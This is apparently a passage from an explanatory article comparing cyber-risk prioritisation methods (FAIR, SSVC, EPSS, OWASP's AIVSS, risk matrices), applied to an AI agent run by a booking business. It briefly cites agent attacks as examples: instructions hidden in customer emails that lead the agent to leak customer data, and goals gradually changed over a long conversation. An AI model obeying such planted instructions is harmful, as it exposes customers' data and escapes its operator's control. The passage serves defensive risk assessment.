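A FAIR analysis starts with a scenario made up of an asset and a threat to it, according to TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk*. The team then estimates ranges for how often a loss will occur and how large it will be, and combines them, usually by simulation. Estimating frequency and size separately also helps the team distinguish controls that make losses rarer from those that make them smaller, such as an alarm that stops an agent after ten unusual queries.

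### Decision trees that output an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does not use scores. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. A team using SSVC answers a few questions about a flaw, then follows a decision tree from the answers to an action.

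CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives a decision tree for organisations that run software made by others. The decision depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how badly it would affect people and the organisation's work. The organisation then defers the fix, includes it in scheduled maintenance, applies it sooner than scheduled ("out-of-cycle"), or stops other work to apply it immediately.

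The tree is meant for software patches, but a team can also use it for an agent threat. For the email theft, the method of attack is well known, anyone can write to the support address, and an attacker can automate the emails. The impact is Medium if the leak does marginal harm to customers and the developer can still take bookings. It is High if the incident also stops an essential function such as taking bookings.

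| Exploitation | Exposure | Automatable | Human impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known method | Open | Yes | Medium | Scheduled |
| Known method | Open | Yes | High | Out-of-cycle |
| Real attackers are using it | Open | Yes | High | Immediate |
| Known method | Controlled, after limiting who can send support mail | Yes | High | Scheduled |

The difference in result between the first two rows depends entirely on the impact. In a pilot of SSVC's first version, raters agreed least on this kind of question. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports that six analysts rated nine vulnerabilities. Kappa was 0.81 for exploitation but only 0.12 for safety impact and 0.15 for impact on the organisation's mission, and it was 0.295 for the final action. Five of the six analysts had written the method, which may have raised agreement. They then improved the definitions but did not repeat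 the test.

Many threats also end up with the same result, since 42 of the tree's 72 paths lead to "scheduled". The tree doesn't include the cost of a fix, so a team with more scheduled fixes than time still has to compare what each fix would save with what it would cost.

The tree's advantage is that the team can see and change the rule behind each result. CERT/CC allows teams with different risk appetites to assign different actions to the same answers, as long as each team documents its choice and applies it consistently. For example, a team could treat every irreversible leak of customer data as out-of-cycle.

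### Exploit-prediction scores

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published software flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a machine-learning model trained on past exploitation and updates its scores daily. The fifth version was released on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company also measured how well the new and old versions rank exploited flaws above others. On its scale, where 1 is perfect, the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514.

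The evidence for EPSS is unusually direct because its developers can compare its predictions with later attacks. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways to choose which flaws to fix.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that addressed an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
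| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | About the same | 47% |

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), an outside study that predates the current version of EPSS, is less favourable. It found that 275 of the exploited flaws it studied (22.4%) had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known.

EPSS can help the booking developer decide how quickly to patch OpenClaw, the email plug-in or the browser, if their flaws are in the public catalogue. It has no score for the threat of a customer hiding instructions in an email, because that threat comes from how the developer connected the agent to the mailbox and database.

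An EPSS score estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere, not the chance of an attack on a particular business. It covers 30 days, so it doesn't match a yearly likelihood scale. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, convert it with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30), which turns a 1% score into about 11.5% over a year. The formula assumes that the score stays constant all year, which they call naive. An earlier study they summarise found that an average of 677 flaws changed score each day.

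Hellsten and colleagues compared EPSS, SSVC, CVSS and a Lockheed Martin system on a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers struck in 2015. The systems disagreed strongly. Some disagreement is expected because CVSS measures severity, EPSS measures exploitation and SSVC recommends an action. A team that switches from one to another may therefore change its priorities even though its platform has not changed.

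### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is designed for agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026) reported in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP starts with a flaw's score from version 4.0 of CVSS and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

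F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M is 1 for absent or weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has validated.

The uplift narrows the range of scores. The table shows the scores for an agent with F = 7.5 and T = 0.97, values used in several of OWASP's examples.

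| CVSS score | Weak controls | Partial controls | Strong controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8, High | 6.5, Medium | 5.2, Medium |
| 5 | 8.6, High | 7.2, High | 5.8, Medium |
| 9 | 9.7, Critical | 8.1, High | 6.5, Medium |

Without effective controls, every flaw in this agent scores at least 7.3 and is therefore High or Critical. The same happens in OWASP's ten worked examples, where CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0. AIVSS rates seven of the ten Critical and three High.

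The AIVSS formula can't measure the value of a fix. Even a control that prevented 99.9% of thefts would lower the score by only a third. The lowest value of M sets this limit, and OWASP says that value is provisional and may change as organisations report how well their controls work. OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores show only order, so teams shouldn't average them or use decimals to rank threats within the same level.

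AIVSS is more useful for suggesting what kind of fix to consider. In one example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals over a long conversation. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the uplift raises the total to 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises teams to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the underlying flaw. The project is also preparing an SSVC decision tree for agents, to be used alongside the scores.

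### The dispute over numbers

Defenders of matrices argue that agent platforms are too new for reliable probability estimates. Nobody knows how many malicious emails a small booking business will receive next year, and a dollar figure can make a guess look like a measurement. A matrix also lets people without statistical training join the discussion, which is part of Talbot's case for it.

Critics reply that a matrix rating depends on the same unknown quantities, which are hidden behind a word such as "moderate". If the rater writes down a range instead, a colleague with better information can correct it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies this approach to attacks that use AI. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. The method represents their uncertainty as probability distributions and uses simulation to calculate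 how uncertain the final result is.

The critics are right about the hidden assumptions, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. In *Modelling cyber risk*, an article about banks, opponents of FAIR object that its results are still guesswork. For example, if the developer in the booking simulation had overlooked the $150,000 loss and given its 10% chance to the $5,000 loss, the expected loss would have fallen from $11,000 to $5,600, and the chance of a ruinous loss from 3.7% to zero. A reader should therefore check how the team chose the largest loss before trusting the high-loss end of the curve.

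The lack of evidence that matrices improve decisions doesn't show that quantitative methods do better. Hubbard and Seiersen say there is evidence that quantitative methods measurably improve risk assessments, but a better assessment can still lead to a poor choice of fix. Cox's simulations support considering costs, but they assume the team already knows the size of each risk. The EPSS results show that predictions can direct patching towards flaws that attackers go on to exploit, but they don't measure the harm prevented. None of this work compares the later losses of teams that used matrices with those of teams that used quantitative methods.

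### When a matrix is enough

A matrix is enough for a first pass through a long list, to decide which threats deserve more work. It is also enough for the clearest cases. If every plausible estimate makes a threat severe and the fix takes an hour, such as switching off a tool that nobody uses, the team should apply the fix without modelling the threat. A threat that is trivial even at the highest plausible estimates can wait.

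The team should estimate savings and costs when two fixes compete for the same time and the matrix puts their threats in the same or neighbouring levels. It should also do this before any large expense, even if the levels are far apart. In the ten-day example, an hour of arithmetic would have been worth $70,000. If varying an input within its plausible range changes which plan is better, the team should measure that input or choose a plan that does reasonably well either way.

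For irreversible or ruinous harm, the team needs a loss-exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than a given amount, or at least a separate estimate of the worst losses. The team should set the highest chance of such a loss it will accept, then choose the plan that stays below that limit with the fewest days of work. It can use any days left in the budget on the fixes that save the most per day.
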